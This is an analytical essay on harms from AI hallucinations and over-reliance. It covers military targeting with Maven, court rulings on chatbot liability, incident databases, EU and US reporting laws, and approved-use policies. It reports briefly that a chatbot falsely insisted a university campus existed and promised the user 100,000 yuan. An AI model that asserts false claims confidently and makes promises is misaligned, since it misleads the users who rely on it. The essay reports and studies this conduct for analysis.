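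In most accounts, the US military had classified the site as an Iranian military facility years earlier, and its database still listed it that way. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, American analysts had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also describes the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures investigators found.

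According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. If so, Maven passed on a record that was no longer accurate, just as the electronics shop's answer relied on an outdated returns policy.

Officials also blame the people who used the software. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If both the staff's and Palantir's accounts are accurate, the staff relied on a check that Palantir did not believe it had promised.

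Three of CNN's sources described a different failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". This fits poorly with the account that staff trusted the software to warn them, unless the sources were describing different people or different parts of the system. Staff who wrongly expect a warning need to know what the software checks, but that wouldn't help those who override warnings, who need more time or a rule that stops them.

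In March, Albergotti (2026) defended the software in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that human analysts had probably put the compound on a target list the US had compiled over decades, and that other people should have reviewed it in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

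The later reports support Albergotti's account of the old record but weaken the conclusion that blaming AI had "turned out to be wrong", because a human error can still lead to a missile strike when software presents it as a recommendation. The accounts also conflict about what Anthropic's language model, Claude, did. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents, while The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

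Even with all the facts, there might be no single person or system to blame. If somebody had updated the database, the site would probably have come off the list. It might also have come off if someone had heeded an alert to re-verify, or if the military's specialists in civilian harm had assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment partly to staff cuts. Because any one of these steps could have saved the school, it makes little sense to assign 60% of the blame to the data and 40% to the people.

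The software's contribution is harder to determine. Without Maven, planners might have taken the same site from the same old list and struck it anyway. But Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, according to Bloomberg, and a slower process might have given someone time to notice the football pitch. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, describes the time operators have for review as "exceedingly small".

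System records might show whether Maven raised the site's priority or merely displayed an existing entry, whether an alert appeared, and how long each reviewer spent on the file. Until the Pentagon publishes such evidence, the case supports the claim that over-reliance on AI may have contributed to the deaths, but not that AI caused them. It also doesn't support Palantir's suggestion that the software can be disregarded, because a system that recommends targets from old data needs a way to handle outdated information.

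### How the origin of an output disappears

In several of these incidents, people put the output into documents that did not show its source. Police wrote a risk report that included a match Copilot had invented, and lawyers cited invented court cases in legal briefs. The advisory group and the judges then read the false output in documents that carried the authority of a police force or a law firm.

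Automation bias is only part of the problem, because people also act on AI output without knowing that it came from AI. A judge who doesn't know that AI contributed to a brief can't trust or distrust the AI. A general warning on Copilot's screen could not have helped Birmingham's advisory group, because the group received the false claim without the warning. The first reader knows where a claim came from and whether it was checked, and can tell later readers by writing "from Copilot, not checked" beside it.

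Software does not always keep a record that could replace such a note. Atherton mentions a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let people have files summarised without an audit log entry, until Microsoft fixed it in August 2025. Such a log would show at most that someone had used the assistant, not which of its sentences ended up in a report.

Outsiders found many of the errors. Rudge exposed Deloitte's false references, an opposing firm exposed Sullivan & Cromwell's, and the inspectorate investigated the invented match. Some of these organisations had staff who could have made the same checks earlier. They may have been less inclined to look because the false material supported what they were trying to show. An invented precedent strengthens a lawyer's motion, and the invented match strengthened the police case for barring supporters. This is an inference from a few cases, but it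 is a reason for organisations to assign the checking to someone who does not need the claim to be true.

### What incident collections cannot show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of AI hallucinations in court. The table shows the list's size on four dates, using figures from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill AI (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

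| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Charlotin's list of court decisions involving invented citations grew nearly twice as fast in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and then at a steady pace. The pace may have leveled off because the problem stopped getting worse, because judges no longer write about every invented citation, or because Charlotin can find and read only so many decisions.

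The earlier acceleration is also ambiguous. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains it, because better detection would also have turned up many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court addressed the use of AI in more than passing, and normally only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. If nobody noticed a fake citation in 2023, no judge wrote about it, and better detection today won't add it to the list unless someone goes back to the old filing.

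These rules make the list reliable evidence that such errors happen, but they leave out every fake citation that nobody caught. If judges and opposing lawyers notice half of the cases in which a party relies on invented material, the 2,184 listed cases would represent about 4,400. If they notice one in 20, the true number would be nearly 44,000. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody has.

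Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. The United States accounts for 1,492 of the cases, or 68%, but that may reflect how many lawsuits Americans file and how easy their court decisions are to search more than how careless their lawyers are. Lawyers as a profession probably look worse than they are, because their opponents gain from exposing their errors. A consultant's internal report or an employer's private decision seldom gets such scrutiny.

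Entries in general collections are also not comparable units. The AI Incident Database assigned 101 incident numbers, from 1153 to 1253, in its roundup for August to October 2025. Incident 1236 is an investment fraud that reportedly began around 2020 and has operated in many countries, while another incident is a single court filing in Australia. Atherton also notes that some events surfaced late and that causation is not always established, so more entries in a quarter do not necessarily mean more harm.

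Summaries can also introduce errors. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, says that West Midlands Police used Copilot "to draft a report". The inspectorate's interviewee described a search whose result ended up in the report, a different use that calls for a different check. The entry carries a notice that AI generated its text. Anyone using the monitor to count AI-drafted police reports would include a case that, on the interviewee's account, belongs in another category.

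Harms are least likely to appear in incident records when the victims never learn of them, as when a worker loses tips because an employer followed a chatbot's advice. An organisation with no recorded incidents may have had no harm or may never have looked for it. It can estimate its error rate only by checking a random sample of outputs, including those that nobody complained about, against independent sources.

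## Who is responsible for the harm

A person harmed by a false output may not be able to get compensation from anyone, even when the harm has been traced to that output. The developer of the model, the company that put it on a website and the professional who passed on its answer can each blame the others. Courts have mostly applied existing rules about careless statements and damaged reputations. The outcome depends a good deal on the kind of harm suffered.

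### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a customer believes the electronics shop's chatbot, pays €900 for a laptop, opens it and can't return it. To win damages for careless misinformation, the customer must prove roughly the same five things Moffatt did against Air Canada, and the claim fails if the shop defeats any one of them.

| Premise | The customer's argument | The usual defence |
|---|---|---|
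| The company made a false or misleading statement | The shop's website said opened laptops could go back | The words were the chatbot's, not the company's |
| It owed the customer care | The shop invited questions about returns | A general tool can't owe a duty to everyone who reads its answers |
| It was careless | The shop never gave the chatbot its policy | The company took the usual precautions, and no one can prevent every error |
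| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | A shop should know its own rules | A warning or a link told the customer to check |
| The customer lost something as a result | The money is gone | The customer would have bought the laptop anyway |

The loss may be smaller than it looks. If the customer can resell the opened laptop for €700, the claim is worth €200, and few people would go to court for that.

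Other kinds of legal claim have fewer requirements. In defamation, the victim is usually not the person who reads the false statement, so the victim need not have relied on it. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding that the company was careless.

### Whose words they are

A Munich court rejected the first defence in a case about the summaries in Google's AI Overviews. Two related publishing companies found that searching for their shop's name with "scam", a word Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary that began by confirming the accusation. The summary tied the publishers to other companies they said they had no connection to. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first page cited did not mention the publishers.

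In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, treated the summary as Google's own statement. The summary had its own wording and headings, and included advice to readers. The judges reasoned that a search engine can't be expected to check every page it lists, but Google can compare its summary with the pages underneath it. They also pointed out that victims would otherwise have nobody to sue, because no outside website had made the accusation.

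The court banned most of the contested statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ban is a preliminary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Security Management. A surgeon recently lost a similar case in Germany, although that court also accepted that Google can be liable for its overviews, as The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words* reports.

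This defence has also failed for deployers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a ruling by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on a German beauty clinic whose chatbot falsely called the clinic's two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. A consumer organisation sued. The court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held the doctors, who run the company, responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had been trained on. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

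The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case about a chatbot's promise. In June 2025, a student asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about a campus. When the student objected, it replied that the campus did exist and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After the student showed it the university's admissions page, its reply acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The student sued there for 9,999 yuan.

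The court held that the promise did not bind the company, for four reasons set out in 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026):

- An AI system is not a legal person and can't act as anyone's agent.
- The company had not used the model to express its own intentions.
- Neither custom nor common opinion made it reasonable to trust a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never said that it would be bound by what the model wrote.

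The second and third reasons would probably not apply to the electronics shop. It runs its chatbot to tell customers its rules, and customers reasonably expect a shop to honour what its website says about returns. The Hangzhou ruling is therefore compatible with Moffatt's victory over Air Canada.

### Whether the company was careful enough

The student also claimed compensation for the false answer itself. The court decided that a company is liable only for harmful errors that result from its own fault. It classed the chatbot as a service, not a product, partly because a chatbot has no specific purpose to test its quality against, and partly because its provider can't adequately foresee or control each answer. The judges also feared that stricter liability would hold back the industry.

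They then described three duties. A provider must strictly screen out illegal content. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with an immediate warning where important interests are at stake. And it must take the industry's usual measures to make answers more accurate. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, explains that the first duty requires a result, so a single illegal output shows fault, while the duty of accuracy requires only reasonable effort. The court found no fault because the company used retrieval and had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window.

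A court in the US state of Georgia took a similar view of OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a model it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that his argument would make OpenAI liable for any mistake "no matter the care it took" (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently.

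Both rulings compare a company's precautions with those of its industry, which is a weakness. As Goldman points out, OpenAI largely sets the standard for its industry, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may struggle. A careless company would also pass if the rest of its industry were equally careless. A claimant would do better to identify a specific, cheap precaution the company failed to take, such as giving the shop's chatbot the returns policy.

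In another Chinese case, a provider lost under a fault standard. In September 2024, the Nanjing lawyer Li Xiaoliang found that the search engine Baidu was suggesting queries about Li's supposed prison sentence. When asked how many years "lawyer Li Xiaoliang" had been sentenced to, Baidu's AI answered three years, for causing an explosion. The answer showed a photograph of Li in a lawyer's robe but linked to a judgment against someone else with the same name.

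Baidu told the courts that it could not have foreseen the error, that its model had trouble telling apart people with the same name, and that the law should protect providers of neutral technology. A Nanjing court found Baidu at fault because its AI had combined the text and the photograph into a new false statement, and an appeal court agreed, as 网易's *AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026) reports. The courts did not hold Baidu liable for the suggested queries. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted by Legal Daily, argues that a provider can guard in advance against high-risk statements such as a false criminal record.

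The Chinese rulings differ largely because the claimants had different things at stake. Chinese law directly protects Li's right to reputation. The student claimed only lost money and opportunities, and the Hangzhou court said such a loss does not make the company's conduct unlawful unless the company also broke a duty of care. Baidu also had more warning, since Li had written to its legal department three days before the answer about the explosion appeared.

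On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court made fault-based liability the default for harm caused by AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court's opinions create no new law but carry considerable practical authority. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent a system is, what its provider did to prevent harm, and how far the parties could foresee and control the risk. A provider may be liable if it fails to act promptly after receiving proper notice that its system is violating someone's personality rights, which include reputation.

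### Whether anyone relied on the answer and lost by it

Walters's case was also weak because the only known reader, Riehl, had not believed the answer. Riehl knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information, and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Within 90 minutes, Riehl had established that the accusation was false. The court held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Walters also conceded that the answer had caused no actual damage.

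The Hangzhou student claimed to have missed a chance to apply and to have spent money on checking and on the lawsuit, but offered no evidence. The court found that the false answer had not materially affected the student's decisions about where to apply.

Even when someone follows a chatbot's advice, the advice may not be the legal cause of the harm that follows. IT之家's *因AI信息前后矛盾影响家庭关系，男子起诉平台要求赔礼道歉* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a man surnamed Shi, who chose the date of his mother's burial on the recommendation of the chatbot Doubao. When he asked again before the burial, he learned that the date was inauspicious, but he had already invited relatives based on the first answer, so he kept the date. A relative was then badly hurt in a traffic accident, and the family blamed the date. A court is unlikely to accept that the date caused the accident. The family quarrel is easier to connect to the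 chatbot, though it is hard to value in money.

Proving loss matters less to claimants who want a correction. Courts ordered Google to stop and Baidu to apologise in writing. Li had also asked for 150,000 yuan in lost earnings, but the court refused damages because the technology was young and Baidu had taken remedial measures, according to Legal Daily. Baidu apologised only after Li applied to have the judgment enforced, and it has since asked for a retrial. Its chatbot no longer answers questions about "lawyer Li Xiaoliang", which stops the false accusation but also hides accurate information about Li and anyone else with that name.

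Cai concludes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that courts in China, Germany and the United States increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. That seems right for false accusations that a provider shows to the public and fails to correct after a complaint. It is much less clear that people who lose money because of a general chatbot's wrong answer can recover it, since the student's claim failed on fault, harm and causation.

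### When a disclaimer protects a company

Disclaimers helped the defendants in both Hangzhou and Georgia, but for different reasons. In Hangzhou, the provider had a duty to warn users and had done so in several prominent places. In Georgia, the warnings affected what the output meant to its reader, Riehl, who had seen them repeatedly and, more importantly, took them seriously.

Walters argued that this makes it too easy to escape liability. A brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits not knowing whether a story is true and tells it anyway. The comparison is good, because a rumour can do harm even when it comes with a caveat. Goldman notes that if a standard warning always defeated a defamation claim, it would be pointless to sue AI companies for defamation. The Georgia ruling does not go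 that far, since it rests on the reader's particular reasons for doubt. The case would have been much harder for the court if the reader had believed the accusation and cancelled a contract with Walters.

The Munich court gave little weight to Google's argument that sensible users would see the links and understand that AI summaries can't be trusted blindly. The judges answered that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by further research, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline that makes sense without the article. Nothing in the summary suggested that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

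That last argument applies to many deployers, because a company that offers a chatbot as the quick way to get an answer can hardly expect customers to look the answer up elsewhere. A disclaimer is therefore most likely to help when the tool is general, the warning is visible beside the answer, and the reader can consult another source. It is least likely to help the electronics shop, because the shop is the source for its own returns policy.

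User agreements often go further than warnings. Under Doubao's, answers are for reference only and users in principle bear the consequences of acting on them. Such a term may bind the person who accepted it, but no user agreement could waive the rights of Li and the Munich publishers, who were complaining about what other people might read. The Hangzhou court also required immediate warnings where important interests are at stake, which suggests that a line in the terms would not be enough for questions such as those about drug doses.

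General warnings seldom change what people do, so a disclaimer can protect a company legally without making its customers safer. Companies would have a better incentive if this protection depended on whether a warning was likely to work as well as whether it was visible.

### Developer, deployer and the person who signs

The electronics shop rents its model from a developer that has never seen the shop's returns policy. The shop chose the task, controls the documents and can test the answers, so it is the obvious defendant when the chatbot generates a false rule. If the shop supplies the right policy and the model reproduces it incorrectly, the developer has contributed more to the harm. The customer will probably still sue the shop, which made the sale, and the shop can try to recover the money under its contract with the developer.

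Experts cited by Legal Daily propose a similar principle, under which each company's duty depends on how far it controlled the technology, could foresee the risk and took part in the use. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to DLA Piper, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning others' share of the blame. If a court found the laptop customer a quarter to blame for ignoring a link to the correct policy, the €200 claim would shrink to €150.

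Courts expect much more of a professional who signs the work. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, a lawyer asked not to be sanctioned because they had not known that AI can invent legal authorities. According to a summary by TDCAA (2025), a Texas prosecutors' association, the court refused because lawyers have a basic duty to read the cases they cite. China's Supreme People's Court now requires parties who use AI for court filings to disclose that use and to verify the laws and cases they cite.

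Ordinary people who publish an output can be responsible too. 北京互联网法院's *案例丨AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026) describes a person who asked an AI system for a video script about a livestreamer's death. The script said that the streamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts against a doctor's advice to rest. The streamer's agency sued the publisher, who showed the court a screen recording of the AI writing the script from several online articles but had not checked those articles or named them in the video. The court ordered an apology and some compensation.

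Responsibility tends to fall on the person who signs the work, as the last one who could have checked it. This is fair to a lawyer who can look up a case in minutes, but less fair to an employee whose manager allows 30 seconds for each draft, since the manager decided how much checking was possible. A professional who has to pay will probably struggle to recover the money from a developer, because courts would expect a trained reader to heed the developer's warnings.

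### What companies must report to regulators

Lawsuits depend on victims who know what happened to them. Reporting laws can expose an incident without such a victim, but they cover only a small part of the harm from false output.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A provider is usually the developer, and high-risk systems include many of those used in medical devices, hiring and credit scoring. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several outcomes:

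- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

As under the OECD's definition of an AI incident, the harm can occur through a human decision. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft says an output that contributes to harm in this way can trigger a report, as long as people used the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. One of the draft's examples is a faulty analysis of a medical image that leads to a wrong diagnosis or treatment. A hospital's system could therefore be involved in a reportable incident even if a doctor approved the diagnosis.

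The duty would still not apply to most false answers. The shop's returns chatbot is not a high-risk system, and a loss of a few hundred euros is not serious harm to property. A separate provision, which the draft does not cover, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

The duty also has little practical effect yet. According to the European Commission's proposal to change the Act, the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

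Two American state laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by a loss of control over one, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of three ways: the model gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours for reporting.

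Ordinary harm from false output would not meet either threshold. If a chatbot gave a nurse the wrong dose and the patient died, nobody would have stolen the model or lost control of it. Even 60 deaths from the same wrong dose would probably not count, because believing a false answer is not one of the listed causes of catastrophe. The EU's rules could require a single death to be reported if the dose came from a high-risk system.

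## Approved use: what a system's output may be used for

Reporting laws apply only after harm has happened. Before then, the organisation that deploys a system has to decide what people may use its output for. An approved use is the set of tasks, users and decisions for which the organisation lets people use that output, along with the conditions that apply. Organisations can easily skip this decision because they have usually approved the tool already, and approving a tool sounds much like approving its uses.

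### An approved tool, an unapproved use

Suppose the electronics shop buys a program that summarises meetings so that people who miss one can catch up. The shop's IT department checks where the supplier stores the recordings and who can open them, then approves the tool.

Some months later, the manager who wants to dismiss a salesperson finds a summary that reads, "Refuses to work towards the new target." The manager copies the sentence into the written case for dismissal. In the recording, the salesperson says that nobody can reach the target while the shop is out of laptops.

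The tool was approved and no data left the company. But the shop had wanted summaries to help people catch up, where a wrong sentence might confuse a colleague for a few minutes. Nobody had asked whether a summary was reliable enough to justify someone losing their job. For that use, the shop should have required the manager to listen to the recording.

An approved use should usually be narrower than the developer's intended purpose. The AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions it specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Summarising business meetings" could cover both uses, so it would not have been enough to decide between them, and the developer knows nothing about the shop's disciplinary procedure.

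An acceptable-use policy would not have helped either. Such policies mainly list things users must not do with a tool, such as uploading customers' data or generating abusive messages, and the manager did none of them.

How people use a system's output can also change the system's legal status. The European Commission gives the example of a system that identifies people who need preventive healthcare. It falls outside one of the AI Act's high-risk categories only as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise people, exclude them or otherwise influence their access to care.

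Employers can also take on a developer's duties without realising it, according to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Suppose Microsoft's policy forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, and someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company could then become the provider of a high-risk system, though it is less clear whether one employee acting alone would be enough.

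### An approval for a benefits assistant

Suppose the shop now wants an assistant that answers employees' questions about parental leave, sick pay, health insurance and pensions. The human resources department (HR) could write the approval on one page.

| Item | What the shop agrees |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about the shop's written benefits rules, and show the relevant passage with each answer |
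| Users | Employees on the shop's standard contract. Agency workers and staff abroad ask HR, because other rules apply to them |
| Decisions the output may inform | Which benefits to look into, which form to request, what to ask HR |
| Decisions it may not inform | Whether someone qualifies, how much they receive, whether a manager grants leave, anything disciplinary |
| Required verification | HR confirms the rule and any deadline in writing, from the current policy, before an employee gives notice of leave or changes their insurance or pension |
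| Who signs | The head of HR, who is responsible for the benefits rules |
| What the system logs | The question, the answer, the date, and the versions of the model and documents. HR adds its confirmation. Only HR can read the log |
| When approval lapses | After 12 months, or when the benefits rules or the model change, until HR has rerun its test questions |

Most people would think of the first three rows on their own. The fourth matters more, because without it a manager could refuse an employee's leave by forwarding the assistant's answer. The employee would then have to dispute an answer that nobody in HR had written or read.

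The verification row misses errors that lead an employee to wait, because waiting involves no form that would prompt HR to check. Suppose new parents have 30 days to add a baby to their health insurance, but the assistant tells one of them 60, and the parent decides to wait. The passage shown with each answer gives the parent a chance to notice the error, but the shop would do better to have the assistant copy deadlines from a list that HR maintains.

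The head of HR signs because they can tell whether an answer is right. The IT department can judge whether the software is secure, but probably not whether a part-time employee qualifies for sick pay.

The log is restricted because questions about benefits can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a plan to leave. If employees thought their managers could read the questions, many would ask a public chatbot instead.

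The lapse date also needs care, because a supplier may update its model every few weeks and a full review each time would be impractical. HR could instead rerun fifty fixed questions with known answers in an hour or two. This could catch an obvious change for the worse, though it would not prove that the new version is safe.

Assistants of this kind already exist. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) examined a company's generative AI search tool for HR questions and surveyed employees recruited from six countries, including Germany, India and the United States. The 25 who replied rated the tool's ease of use, helpfulness and trustworthiness. These ratings don't measure whether the tool gave employees answers that were wrong for their own country, which is the kind of error the "users" row is meant to prevent.

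### What the EU's AI Act requires

Two articles of the AI Act come close to requiring an approved use for high-risk systems. The first, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. People must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

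When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. This may not be enough, judging by the ETS language tests, where two members of staff also had to agree.

Article 26 covers the deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must:

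- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace
- tell people when the system makes or assists with decisions about them, in the areas the Act lists as high-risk

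*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This seems right about context. Whether someone in HR checks an answer depends on how many other answers are waiting, which the provider doesn't control. The "necessary support" mentioned in Article 26 could include enough time, but the article doesn't say so.

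Neither article applies yet. Like the reporting duty for high-risk systems, they start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also weakened a duty on all deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

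The benefits assistant might never be high-risk. The closest official example, on the European Commission's *Employment* page, is a system that answers new employees' questions about company policies. That system falls outside the rules on recruitment, but it may be high-risk if it affects the terms of someone's employment, feeds into performance evaluations or monitors workers. If the shop uses the assistant only as approved, the assistant just explains the benefits rules. If HR starts granting or refusing leave based on its answers, the shop will find it much harder to argue that the assistant is exempt.

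### Voluntary standards

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. One of its controls is that people use a system according to its intended uses and documentation. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation following the standard must list every control and justify in writing why it has included or excluded it. The shop could use its one-page approval as evidence for the intended-use control. An auditor could then check whether staff kept to the page, but that check would not show whether the shop chose sensible uses.

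NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. It has 72 subcategories of good practice, and NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024. The profile's 12 risks include confabulation, its word for hallucination, and "human-AI configuration", which covers automation bias and over-reliance. These categories can help a company decide which risks to consider. But no general framework can determine whether a meeting summary is good enough to base a dismissal on, so someone at the shop has to decide.

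### How use drifts

People's use of a system can drift from what was approved, even when the approval was good. Suppose the benefits assistant also drafts HR's emails. At first, an HR officer checks every draft against the policy. After three weeks without a mistake, the officer only skims them. Then a colleague adds a button that sends a draft with one click, and by the summer staff send the drafts as written, although nobody decided to remove the check. The shop could detect this by measuring how long drafts stay open before someone sends them, since four seconds is too short to check a pension rule.

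Answers from internal tools reach customers in much the same way. A shop assistant might ask an internal tool whether a charger fits a laptop, then read the answer to a customer but leave out the tool's warning to check with the manufacturer. In the Birmingham case, a search result became part of a police risk report, and in the California case, one lawyer's outline became a court brief.

Staff may also use unapproved AI tools, a practice known as shadow AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%), and some people evidently used both. In the same survey, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

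These figures are self-reported, and people who hide AI use from an employer may also hide it from a researcher, so the 44% could be too low. But it covers any breach of policy, including harmless ones, so it does not measure how many employees acted on output they should have checked.

Unapproved use can also begin without anyone installing anything. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, points out that suppliers add AI features to software that companies already have. Its review of industry surveys also found that unapproved applications often stay in use for long periods. This can happen in a growing number of workplaces. AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to US Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite.

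Security teams worry about shadow AI mostly because it leaks data. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot. The danger from the output gets less attention. For example, an employee who asks a public chatbot about parental leave may well get a rule typical of other employers rather than their own.

There is much less evidence about people using an approved tool's output in unapproved ways. These surveys measured who uses AI and whether they have permission, but not how often a draft goes out unread or an internal answer reaches a customer. Individual cases show that this happens, but nobody knows how common it is.

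### What the largest companies disclose

If approved uses were widespread, one might expect large companies to mention the problem that approval addresses. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 companies for acknowledgements of 24 risks from AI. The companies were the world's 100 largest by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900.

| Risk acknowledged | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) | 95% confidence interval for the estimate |
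|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 0.6% to 5.5% |
| False information | 16% | 8.8% | 4.3% to 13.3% |
| Any of the 24 risks | 68% | 38% | 30% to 46% |

Of the 100 largest companies, 96 deploy AI in their work or products. Experts in a companion survey rated deployers' responsibility for dealing with over-reliance at 4.1 out of 5, yet only 6% of those 96 companies mentioned the risk. Even in the sectors that the experts considered extremely vulnerable to over-reliance, 13% of the companies mentioned it.

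The companies that did mention it addressed it differently. L'Oréal promises in its code of ethics not to "over rely on algorithmic decision-making without safeguards and human oversight". Salesforce warns that automation bias can amplify errors. Microsoft cautions in its notes on its office assistant that users may accept incorrect output, and gives the example of a doctor. L'Oréal's sentence comes closest to a commitment, but it doesn't specify which decisions it covers or what the safeguards are.

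The percentages count companies that acknowledged the risk, including any that did nothing about it. Saeri and colleagues also looked at what companies do, and found that 71 of the 100 largest reported at least one measure against AI risks. They had planned to match each measure to a risk but dropped the plan because companies rarely gave enough detail, so the study doesn't show how many large companies have a response to over-reliance.

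A company's silence is also weak evidence, because the researchers excluded internal staff policies that companies had not deliberately published, and an approved use would normally appear in those policies. A company could have a careful approval for every system and still count as acknowledging nothing. The researchers invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 of the 173 that received the email replied. The category is also broader than over-reliance on wrong answers, since it includes emotional dependence on chatbots.

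The study is good evidence that outsiders can't tell whether large companies control how people use AI output. To find out, an investor or regulator would have to ask for the approvals and a record showing that people follow them.

### Whether strict approval defeats itself

Checking a system's answers uses up some of the time the system saves. Suppose the benefits assistant answers 400 questions a month, each of which would have taken HR 10 minutes. That saves about 67 hours. If HR spent 6 minutes checking each answer, the checks would take 40 hours and the saving would fall to about 27.

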